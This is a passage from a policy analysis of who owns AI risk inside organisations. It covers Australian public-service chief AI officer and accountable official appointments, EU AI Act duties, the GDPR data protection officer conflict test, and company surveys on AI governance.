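| CIO | Deep knowledge of technology, and AI plans that fit the IT systems | A "tech-first mentality" that overlooks people, culture and policy; too much attention to internal systems |
| Chief data officer | Understanding of data governance, quality and privacy | Too much emphasis on data, at the expense of wider governance and better services |
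| Accountable official | Strong governance and clear responsibility for outcomes | A focus on risk aversion and compliance that stifles innovation |
| Business leader | AI tied to business goals and practical results | Loss of the wider governance view; policy implications overlooked |
| Policy leader | AI tied to service delivery and public values | Too little attention to technical detail; policy constraints that slow adoption |

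The entry for the CIO only partly supports the suspicion about technology executives. Finance expected a CIO to miss human and policy matters, but its comparison did not mention security, and it raised compliance as a concern about the AO. Finance also wanted someone to promote AI, so some of the things it feared a CIO would overlook were opportunities rather than harms.

Finance gave no evidence for these entries, which are its own judgements about how a person's job shapes what they notice. It listed a likely blind spot for every background. If Finance is right, an agency that chooses a policy leader over its CIO will still have a blind spot, though a different one.

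The pack argues that an agency needs two officials to provide both "brake and accelerator". CAIOs promote AI adoption, and AOs make sure it is done safely. CAIOs must also be willing to challenge the agency's usual processes and assumptions, which would be awkward for an official who also administers those processes. Finance accepted that smaller agencies might combine the posts, but advised those that did to spell out how one person would handle the tension between being "both advocate and guardian".

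Finance gave AOs a bigger role than the DTA does. Under Finance's pack, AOs set the risk boundaries within which CAIOs work and are responsible for high-risk use cases. Under the DTA rules that took effect three weeks later, the use case owner handles a high-risk system and the AO reports it. An AO who follows Finance will therefore act rather like a risk owner, while the DTA rules allow the AO to remain an administrator.

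### How agencies filled the second post

Late in 2025, iTnews asked 30 agencies about their plans for the chief AI officer (CAIO) role, and 14 disclosed them (*Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*, 2025). Seven had given the role to an existing senior executive or planned to, three wanted a standalone CAIO, and four were undecided. Most of the other 16 did not reply, so these figures give only a rough idea of what agencies as a whole intended.

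Several agencies had chosen, or planned to choose, the kind of person Finance had warned about. At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the CIO was the AO and the new CAIO reported to the CIO. The Australian Federal Police planned to give both posts to an executive it described as "effectively CIO". The securities regulator planned to give both to its head of data analytics and AI, and APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* shows it had done so by March 2026.

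The rules allowed agencies to combine the chief AI officer role with that of CIO or chief data officer. The Department of Finance said in its public explanation of the new role, *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*, that this would make sense for some agencies, and asked only that the choice be deliberate.

Of the 106 agencies that had to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) by 1 July 2026, 104 met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). One of the other two was created that day. The number of agencies and other government bodies with a CAIO rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 two weeks later. CAIOs reportedly get no extra pay, and many probably do the job on top of an existing role.

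Because of the late rush, many CAIOs also had little say in the plans they were supposed to lead. Social Cyber's editorial *AI "Accountable Officials" In the APS* pointed out that agencies had to settle their strategic position on AI by mid-June, before the deadline for appointing a CAIO.

The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, told a Senate hearing in May that agencies' leadership on AI had been "patchy", and that the new officers needed to be "driving it and responsible for it". The head of the department, Matt Yannopoulos, told the same hearing that the appointments were not about distributing or diluting governance. Responsibility had belonged to the AO, so the minister's description makes the division between the two posts less clear.

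The government's list of appointments, on GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service*, includes the agencies but not the names or job titles of their CAIOs. This makes it hard to tell what kinds of people hold the post across the whole public service.

### Who the accountable officials are

Accountable officials (AOs) are easier to trace. Agencies don't have to publish who their AO is, but a 2025 review by the law firm Mallesons, *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, found that almost all the transparency statements gave a name or a role. *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) collects the statements every day and keeps each version. By mid-2026, 112 of the 126 agencies it followed had published one, according to its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*.

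The table below covers 14 agencies whose statements give an AO's title. They came up in searches of the tracker, official sites and press coverage, so they are not a random sample. Each agency counts once, however many AOs it has, under the latest title found between late 2025 and October 2026. Agencies are classified by title alone. "Mixed" means the title combines technology or data with other work, and "shared" means a technology executive and an operations executive hold the post together.

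| Agency | Accountable official | Kind of post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Services | Chief Information Officer | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| Industry, Science and Resources | Chief Information Officer | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| Treasury | Chief Information Officer | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| National Archives | Chief Information and Data Governance Officer | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
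| Office of Financial Management | Manager, Data and Digital Solutions | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| Securities and Investments Commission | Senior Executive Leader, Data, Analytics and AI | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission | Chief Digital Information Officer; Director of AI | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
| Digital Health Agency | Branch Manager, Architecture | Technology or data | APS AI Tracker |
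| Prime Minister and Cabinet | First Assistant Secretary, Digital Security and Workplace Operations | Mixed | APS AI Tracker |
| Education | First Assistant Secretary, Strategy, Data and Measurement | Mixed | APS AI Tracker |
| Digital Transformation Agency | AI Branch Manager; Chief Operating Officer | Shared | APS AI Tracker |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Chief Operating Officer; Chief Information Officer | Shared | iTnews |
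| Electoral Commission | First Assistant Commissioner, Corporate Services and Governance | Corporate | APS AI Tracker |
| National Audit Office | Chief Operating Officer | Corporate | ANAO |

In eight of the 14 agencies, every accountable official holds a technology or data post, though the chief information officer is the sole accountable official in only three. Only the Electoral Commission and the National Audit Office gave the role entirely to executives without technology or data in their titles. No agency chose its top lawyer, a chief risk officer or the head of a service that the public uses.

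Other sources identify the AO at four more agencies. Foreign Affairs and the federal police chose technology executives, as described above. The Tax Office appointed its chief data officer, according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. IP Australia, which administers patents and trade marks, chose its deputy director general. With these four included, 11 of 18 agencies have only technology or data executives in the role.

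A few doubtful classifications could shift the total. The Digital Health Agency's "Architecture" presumably means IT architecture, and the archives' information governance officer may think more like a records manager than an engineer. The count still fits the argument's first premise reasonably well, because the rules leave the choice open and agencies tend to choose technology executives. As in the US, it fits much less well if the owner of AI risk is the person who answers for a particular system. Those people are listed on internal registers, so the public cannot count them.

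Some agencies have changed their accountable officials (AOs). In late 2025, the audit office's chief operating officer and CIO shared the role, but the chief operating officer now holds it alone. Lucy Poole, a deputy head of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), told the chairs of agencies' audit committees that AI is "not just a technology problem for the IT branch" (Poole, 2026). The DTA's own AOs are its chief operating officer and the manager of its AI branch, who replaced the chief technology officer in the role.

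### One official or two

The case for two officials is mostly about incentives. An executive whose success depends on how much AI the agency uses has a reason to rate the risks low, and may do so sincerely. Two executives with opposing duties are more likely to disagree openly, so that the head of the agency can settle the dispute.

IP Australia considered giving the two roles to different people and decided against it. Its deputy director general became AO in November 2024 and CAIO in February 2026. ANAO reports that the agency thought appointing two people would create "a dichotomy" at odds with its risk framework and culture. This is a serious argument, because an official who has to answer for both the harm and the savings can't dismiss the harm as a colleague's responsibility. Dividing the work can also leave nobody clearly in charge, as seems to have happened with the chat tools at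 the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Social Cyber saw drawbacks either way, with competing priorities when one executive holds several roles and blurred accountability when several executives share them.

The audit of IP Australia gives some idea of how the combined post has worked, although the official had held it for only a few months. ANAO judged the agency's use of AI in patent work "largely effective", but 12 of the 30 AI tools in use had no documented risk assessment and five had only a draft. The agency's AI policy did not define the duties of a use case owner or identify who held the role. None of the four tools in patent examination had an up-to-date IT security assessment. These security gaps suggest that AI risk does not always narrow toward security, since one would then expect the fewest gaps there. A simpler explanation is that the agency had deployed the tools before the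 current rules existed and was still catching up.

IP Australia also has a panel that reviews risk assessments, with specialists in IT security, IT architecture, data governance, law and risk. The panel is broader than one an IT department would assemble by itself, but none of its standing members represents patent applicants or specialises in fairness.

Appointing two officials doesn't guarantee that they will bring different points of view. At Foreign Affairs, both work in technology, and the CAIO, who is meant to challenge the department's assumptions, would have to challenge their own boss. The National Archives and the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission also drew both officials from technology or data. Two technologists might argue hard about how fast to adopt AI without either raising unfair treatment. The Electoral Commission's arrangement looks more promising, because its CIO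 promotes AI as CAIO and an executive from corporate services and governance is the AO.

The relative rank of the two officials also matters. At the Department of Social Services, the chief AI officer is in the top band of the senior executive service, and the accountable official is the chief information officer. The chief AI officer, who promotes AI, is therefore at least as senior as the accountable official who is supposed to restrain it.

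A large agency seems better off with two officials, provided that they come from different parts of the agency and neither reports to the other. In a small agency, one official with explicit duties in both roles is defensible. Nobody appears to have compared how many problems each arrangement catches, so these judgments rest more on argument than on evidence.

Separating the officials at the top also doesn't remove the conflict of interest within individual projects. A manager who asks for an AI tool to process claims may become its use case owner, and would then be accountable for its impact assessment. A cross-government AI Review Committee now gives independent advice on the most sensitive or high-risk systems before agencies deploy them. The advice is non-binding, and Poole told the audit chairs that accountability stays with the agency.

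## The EU AI Act: duties on organisations, with no named executive

The US and Australian governments each told their agencies which posts to create. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers private companies as well as public bodies, instead places duties on organisations. Each one can decide which of its executives will carry them out, and the Act does not require it to appoint a chief AI officer.

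The duties fall mainly on providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use the system. The Act's scope article, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell into the EU even if they have no office there.

The Act comes closest to naming a person when it requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a declaration that the system complies. Annex V requires the declaration to include the signer's name and function, but the Act doesn't specify which function the signer must hold.

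This supports the first half of the argument's first premise, that rules leave the choice of risk owner open. EU data protection law largely rules out the data protection officer, but not the CIO.

### Five provisions that reach inside the organisation

Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk AI. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its purpose, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits.

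Providers of these systems must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires them to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious those risks are in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and choose safeguards. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Lawmakers did not specify who accepts this risk, so it could be a head of product, a CIO or a committee.

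Article 9 also affects which risks get noticed, because it covers only those the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. If a hospital's doctors slowly lose a skill because they rely on a diagnostic tool, the provider could argue that this is the hospital's problem.

Providers must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for building, testing and monitoring the product. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 things the system must include. The last is "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for the other 12. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an organisation to decide who owns AI risk, and it lets the provider choose who holds each responsibility.

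Regulators and standards bodies have started to say more about how organisations should assign accountability for AI. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, devotes about seven pages of its *Quality management system guideline* to the accountability framework, more than to communication, documentation and resources combined. The German engineering association VDE describes a 2025 draft of the European standard on the subject. Under that draft, the provider's compliance strategy should assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation. "Top management" refers to a level of seniority rather than a particular job, so a CIO, a lawyer or a chief executive could qualify.

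The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If a retailer uses software to rank job applicants, the overseer might be an experienced recruiter who can set the ranking aside. The article expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for this purpose.

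The person who oversees a high-risk AI system does not have to be the one who owns its risks. But if a deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Someone therefore needs the power to switch the system off, and a recruiter who oversees a hiring system may well not have it.

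Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer, and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. Like the impact assessments that US agencies write, this makes the organisation consider people outside it. The retailer with the hiring software is exempt unless it counts as providing a public service.

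The fifth provision, Article 4, covers AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the systems they work with. It applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their AI is high-risk. It is about training, so it affects what staff can notice more than who makes decisions.

### What applies now

Only the AI literacy duty applies today. The European Union weakened it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

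The four duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. Lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | All providers and deployers | Applies since February 2025 | Support literacy instead of ensuring it |
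| Article 9, risk management | Providers of high-risk AI | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Date only |
| Article 17, quality management | Providers of high-risk AI | Same dates as Article 9 | Date; more allowance for an organisation's size |
| Article 26, human oversight | Deployers of high-risk AI | Same dates as Article 9 | Date only |
| Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 | Date; deployers may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |

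The duties will reach some systems later than these dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit parts of Articles 9 and 17 for some regulated products where other EU laws already give at least the same protection.

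The standards are arriving slowly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, had come out that month and that the others were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, so many companies will probably copy their division of responsibilities from the quality management standard rather than invent one.

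### How the Code of Practice divides responsibility

EU rules cover internal responsibility in much more detail for the most powerful AI models. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and stricter ones for models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet the stricter duties. It requires companies to examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

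A company that signs up to the chapter agrees to divide responsibility for these risks into four parts. It can adapt the division to its own structure, but the Code also describes one arrangement that will count as good enough:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and hand narrower responsibilities to the managers below them.
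- Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a culture where employees can raise concerns.

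This arrangement separates most of the jobs that people group together as owning AI risk. It gives ownership to the person with the most control over the danger, who also has the most to gain from launching the model. OMB made a similar choice for US agencies, but the Code addresses the conflict of interest more firmly by going beyond OMB's independent reviewer and putting a second executive with no stake in the product in charge of the assessments.

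None of the executives given as examples is a CIO, a security chief or a general counsel. The suggested owners are still technologists of a kind, but a head of research at an AI company has a very different job from someone who keeps a bank's computers running. The suspicion that technology executives narrow AI risk toward security was about executives who run computer systems, not heads of research.

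The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. A hospital or insurer that only uses a chatbot has no duties under the Code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs call it a voluntary tool, and the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies can show compliance in other ways. The underlying duties are compulsory, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

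Others may still use the Code as a model. The evaluation group METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. This sample policy for an imaginary AI developer includes a section on defining who is responsible for risk.

### The data protection officer, a role the law does name

EU lawmakers have required organisations to create a specific role before. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO monitors compliance, deals with the regulator, and advises the organisation on its duties and, when asked, on data protection impact assessments.

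The law protects the DPO's independence. The organisation can't instruct the DPO on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. DPOs may have other duties, but the organisation must make sure those duties do not create a conflict of interests.

The DPO is not a risk owner, because the organisation decides whether to go ahead with a use of personal data, while the DPO checks and advises. Of the four jobs, the DPO is responsible for part of the assessment and part of carrying out policy, but has no authority to approve.

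The GDPR also sets the professional perspective of the role by requiring a DPO to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The AI Act sets no comparable perspective for whoever ends up owning AI risk. Its closest provision, Article 26, requires whatever competence is needed for the particular system.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, which represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies also made him their DPO. They removed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and X-FAB argued that one person could not do both jobs. FC sued and won in two German courts. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

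The CJEU held that the GDPR allows a DPO to have a second job. A conflict of interest arises if that job would involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review them independently. National courts must decide case by case, based on how the organisation works and its policies.

The Court left FC's own case to the German judges, and in June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled against FC. It reasoned that a works council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to use them, so its chair could not independently check those decisions.

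### What a similar test would mean for a CIO

Suppose the AI Act had a similar rule for the person who reviews AI risk. A CIO who had chosen the company's chatbot, connected it to the customer database and paid for it from the IT budget would have determined its methods. If the chatbot began as an IT initiative, the CIO would also have set its objectives. The CIO could not then be its independent reviewer.

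Privacy law already comes close to this result. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted before the ruling list the head of IT among the posts likely to conflict with being DPO. *Two hats, many clashes*, by the law firm Matheson, gives the example of a DPO who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer, a combination it describes as common at Irish and multinational businesses. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* describes a fine of 4 million kroner that Norway's data protection authority imposed for similar reasons, and says that a 2023 enforcement exercise by the EU's data protection board found conflicts at a surprising number of companies.

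But the test would not stop a CIO from owning AI risk, because an owner has to make the decisions that an X-FAB reviewer must stay out of. Applied to AI, the ruling supports giving the two roles to different people, but it gives little guidance on who the owner should be.

The test would also disqualify some executives outside technology. The head of a claims department who wants an AI tool for processing claims sets its objectives, and would fail as reviewer for the same reason. So would most chief AI officers whose job is to promote adoption. A chief risk officer or general counsel would usually pass, except when reviewing tools their own departments use. FC failed because of a job representing employees, which was not a technology role. The test measures power over the decision, so a reviewer who passes can still have a narrow view of what might go wrong.

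For now, the rule affects the DPO most. A company probably breaches the GDPR if its DPO decides which AI systems to run and how they will use personal data. Many companies might see their privacy officer, who may also be the DPO, as the obvious person to take charge of AI, since the officer already writes impact assessments and knows the regulator. The DPO can advise on AI and help assess it, but full ownership looks unsafe wherever a system handles personal data, as most of the Annex III uses do.

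### Do lawyers take over by default?

The Act does not assign the work, so someone inside each organisation has to take it on. A plausible guess is that legal and compliance staff do, because a new regulation looks like their business. If so, the Act would help explain why organisations would come to treat AI risk mainly as a matter of legal compliance, which the argument about narrowing does not explain.

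Good public figures on who leads preparation for the Act are hard to find. Surveys tend to ask who is responsible for AI in general, and that may not be the same person. The available evidence is mixed, and comes from the duties themselves and the kind of help on offer.

Several things do favour the lawyers. The first item on Article 17's list is a strategy for regulatory compliance. Privacy staff have a natural claim to the fundamental rights assessment, and the Omnibus strengthened that claim by letting deployers copy or refer to parts of a data protection assessment. The delay probably helps too, because the main duties are a year or more away and much of the current work is reading the rules, classifying systems and tracking amendments. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act is a tool for people who do this work professionally.

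The later work is much less legal. Article 17 also requires procedures for design verification, testing and data management, which a legal department couldn't write alone. Medical device makers already have quality managers who do this kind of work, and Article 17 lets these companies add the AI requirements to their existing systems. Banks and insurers can meet most of Article 17 through the internal governance rules they already follow under financial law. Companies in each industry will probably give the work to whoever handled their last big regulation, and in many industries that person is not a lawyer.

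The default theory seems about right for the preparation happening now, but doubtful as a forecast. Even where lawyers lead, they may be administering a policy while a product manager or business head still decides whether to accept a system's risk.

The theory also changes how to interpret evidence that an executive focuses on a narrow range of risks. If a European CIO's risk register were full of compliance items, the CIO's training might have little to do with it, because the company faces fines for breaking the Act and any executive would want those risks on the list.

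### Does naming the risks matter more than naming the assessor?

The Act can also be read as making the choice of executive less important than it seems, because it specifies what the assessor must look for. An IT chief assessing a benefits system has to list the groups it could harm, and how, so an assessment that covers only security isn't enough. If this works, it weakens the argument's fourth premise, that the owner's view becomes the organisation's view.

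The text gives this reading some support. Article 9 starts from health, safety and fundamental rights. In the Omnibus, the European Union names five AI-specific risks that the high-risk rules address. One is a security risk, vulnerability to attack. The others are bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, and lack of transparency.

Article 27 has the most searching questions, but its weakness is that most private companies will never have to answer them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for public bodies and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny. If so, a government could presumably also specify who in its agencies must do the assessment. The Act sets standard fines for deployers that breach their duties under Article 26 but not for those that breach Article 27, leaving those penalties largely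 to national law.

A required heading also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Under "specific risks of harm" to older job applicants, an assessor could report a careful test of the scores by age, or write only that the supplier has confirmed the tool is fair. The answer depends on whether the assessor knows how to run such a test and thinks it worth the trouble. The Omnibus removed one obstacle by allowing deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but it states that this creates no obligation to do so.

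A rule that lists the risks to assess probably does more to stop an organisation from overlooking a whole category of harm than a rule that names a responsible executive. Within each category, what the organisation finds probably depends more on the assessor's skills than on the list. A rule could both list the risks and call for a skilled assessor. The GDPR roughly does this for privacy, with a compulsory assessment of high-risk processing and an independent expert to advise on it.

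Evidence on whether an assessor's profession affects which risks they find should start to become available after December 2027. Deployers covered by Article 27 must notify the national market surveillance authority of their assessment results, using a standard questionnaire. The authorities will then have answers to the same questions about similar systems, assessed by lawyers, IT managers or programme heads in different organisations. If the authorities also recorded the assessor's job, which Article 27 does not require, researchers could compare what each profession found.

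## Company practice: from IT chiefs to safety officers at AI developers

Private companies get far less instruction than government agencies on who should own AI risk. Few publish their choice, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, whose results differ widely. Respondents name the CIO or head of IT most often, by a clear margin, as the person who decides on AI purchases. No profession comes close to a majority for governing AI, though privacy officers, lawyers, security chiefs and risk officers all have sizeable shares.

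The companies that build the most advanced AI models assign AI risk differently, usually to a chief executive or a scientist whose written remit covers catastrophic risks.

### What the surveys found

The strongest figure for technology executives comes from Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), which found that the CIO or head of IT decides which AI to buy and adopt in 42% of the organisations surveyed. A chief data or AI officer decides in another 16%, and the chief executive in 10%. Asked who is ultimately accountable when AI causes a problem, 37% named the CIO or head of IT.

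Schellman argues that the executive who buys an AI system is usually also the one who takes the blame if it fails, and so has a reason to see the purchase as low-risk. That is plausible, but the 42% and the 37% could be nearly the same companies or, in principle, entirely different ones, so these figures can't establish how often it happens.

Many executives are unsure who makes decisions about AI. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reported a survey by the advisory firm Pearl Meyer in which 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes these decisions, compared with 53% of board members and 57% of managers below the top level. Top executives, who are the most likely to own AI risk, were therefore the least certain, though only 116 people took part and each group was small.

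A few months earlier, Pearl Meyer had asked a different question, about who is accountable for AI strategy. *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026) reported that 32% of executives chose the top team as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the top team and 17% heads of functions such as finance and legal. A co-author of the survey thought executives worried less than boards about ownership because so many of them already had some part in AI.

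The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) asked which function has primary responsibility for AI governance. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) puts IT at 17%, behind privacy (22%) and legal and compliance (22%), and ahead of data governance (10%), ethics and compliance (6%) and security (5%).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the functions in yet another order. Information security came first with 21%, followed by risk and compliance (19%), dedicated AI governance roles (17%), data and analytics (13%), engineering (8%) and legal (6%). Risk and compliance gained six percentage points in a year, more than any other function. The figures come from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey describes in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026).

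In other surveys, many respondents placed responsibility at the top of the company. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) dates to July 2024, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board did. Respondents named two leaders on average. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 28% gave ultimate responsibility to the board or executives, 18% to the CIO or chief technology officer and 13% to the CISO, while 20% did not know. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) reports that 31% of chief executives named themselves. Among in-house lawyers, 20% named the legal department, according to Lexology PRO's *Who owns AI risk when nobody fully owns AI governance?* (2026).

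| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schellman | 525 US professionals involved with AI, at companies with 500 or more staff and at least $100 million in revenue; April–May 2026; unweighted | Who is primarily responsible for AI purchasing; who is ultimately accountable when risks emerge | Certifies companies' AI governance |
| Pearl Meyer, in Gerut | 116 directors, chief executives, other executives and managers; May–June 2026 | Whether it is consistently clear who makes AI decisions | Advises on executive pay and leadership |
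| IAPP, in Fuelle and Sentinella | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories; spring 2024 | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance | Professional body for privacy staff; its co-publisher, Credo AI, sells governance software |
| McKinsey, in Stanford HAI | About 500 organisations, none in China; December 2025–January 2026 | Which business function has primary responsibility for AI governance | Sells advice on AI |
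| McKinsey | Almost 1,500 people worldwide; July 2024 | Who oversees AI governance | Sells advice on AI |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy; 2026 | Who bears ultimate responsibility | Professional body for many of the people who answered |
| BSI | The chief executives among more than 850 business leaders in eight countries; 2025 | Whether they are primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk | Sells AI standards, training and certification |
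| Lexology PRO | More than 120 in-house legal professionals; 2026 | Whether legal is the primary owner of AI governance | Sells information to lawyers |

### Why the figures disagree

The surveys disagree partly because buying AI, setting the strategy for it, governing it and answering for its harm are different jobs, so employees of the same company could name different owners and all be right. Suppose an insurer buys a chatbot for its customers. The CIO signs the contract, the chief executive decides how far the company should rely on AI, a privacy officer runs the reviews, and the board answers to the regulator if the chatbot misleads people about their cover.

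The answer options also affect the results. The AI Index results have no category for IT as a whole, so a respondent whose CIO runs AI governance had to choose another, perhaps security, data or engineering. Those three total 42%, compared with 30% for risk and compliance, legal, and internal audit and ethics combined. But the security category also includes fraud and privacy, so the 42% could include companies where a privacy lawyer runs AI governance.

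People also tend to name their own department. Lawyers were more than three times as likely as respondents in the AI Index survey to name legal, though most of the lawyers still named somebody else. The IAPP surveys many privacy professionals, and Ashley Casovan, who runs its AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that this introduces "a little bias". A better survey would ask several people at the same company and compare their answers.

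An organisation can make a department responsible for AI risk without making any one person accountable. Only 5% of organisations in the AI Index had no function with primary responsibility. But in a survey covered by PPC Land's *Most companies run GenAI, almost none can control it, report finds*, 29% of respondents said their organisation had no single accountable owner for AI risk.

Some figures in circulation do not measure who owns AI risk. AdExchanger gives 67% as the share of companies where the privacy function has primary responsibility for AI governance. This is probably a misreading of Fuelle and Sentinella's report, in which 67% is the share of respondents at privacy-led organisations who felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act. The IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance work, but that could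 include someone who reviews a few AI contracts each month and does not own the company's AI risk.

The surveys only partly support the argument's first premise, that organisations mostly pick technology executives. Technology executives are probably the largest single group of owners, especially in big US companies, but "mostly" is too strong. Support for the premise is strongest on purchasing, which is very different from accepting the risk of a particular system.

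### Technology, legal and dedicated offices

BSI found little evidence that any model of AI accountability consistently works better than the others. It observes that companies tend to put AI wherever authority already lies, so a company with a powerful CIO leaves it with the CIO.

The drug maker Moderna has an unusual version of the IT-led arrangement. It merged IT with human resources and made a chief people and digital technology officer accountable for AI. Tracey Franklin, the first person in that post, had been Moderna's head of human resources. Survey researchers would probably count Franklin as a technology executive, although someone with a human resources background might think first about how AI changes people's jobs.

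In the IAPP data, only 36% of respondents at organisations where IT led AI governance felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act, against 67% where privacy led and 74% where ethics and compliance led. Fuelle and Sentinella's conclusion that IT is a poor candidate for the main responsibility goes further than this evidence allows. IT led at 28% of organisations that did not use AI, but at only 10% to 13% of those using it for purposes such as data analysis or dealing with customers. Organisations that do not use AI have had little reason to prepare for the Act, and just 19% of their respondents felt confident. Confidence is also a poor measure of compliance, and an even poorer measure of safety.

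Randstad, a recruitment company, runs AI governance from its joint legal and data protection department. In 2018, that department was the first to spot the legal implications of more advanced AI, and it brought in IT. The two departments agreed on AI principles in 2019. A working group now handles daily operations, and a steering committee makes the main decisions, including those about cross-border uses. A separate Data Ethics Advisory Board can take up ethical questions on its own initiative.

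Randstad has good reason to put lawyers in charge, because the EU and Colorado both treat recruitment AI as high-risk. Its ethics board also guards against a purely legal view. The board could object that a tool for ranking candidates treats some of them unfairly, even if a lawyer had approved it as legal in every country where Randstad operates.

At the payments company Mastercard, AI governance grew out of the privacy and data strategy teams, which had worked together on EU privacy law before the company combined them in 2022. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. They screen AI projects and concentrate on those that use personal information or might affect people, society or Mastercard's reputation. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.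 Because the screeners consider effects on people and society, they should notice more than legal risks, though how much more depends on who they are.

Some companies have a dedicated office for responsible AI. IBM first gave the job to its Chief Privacy Office, later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office adapted a privacy assessment tool to cover AI, and added project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance. Other compliance specialists work in the business units and help with assessments there. A separate AI Ethics Board, with members from many disciplines, decides on ethics policy and practice.

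To find problems that its own staff might miss, the Data & Trust Office at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS lets any employee join its "Purple Team", which tests AI systems for weaknesses before the company releases them. A customer service worker, for example, might try questions that no engineer or lawyer would think of. The profession of the office's head therefore matters less, provided that the head acts on what the testers report.

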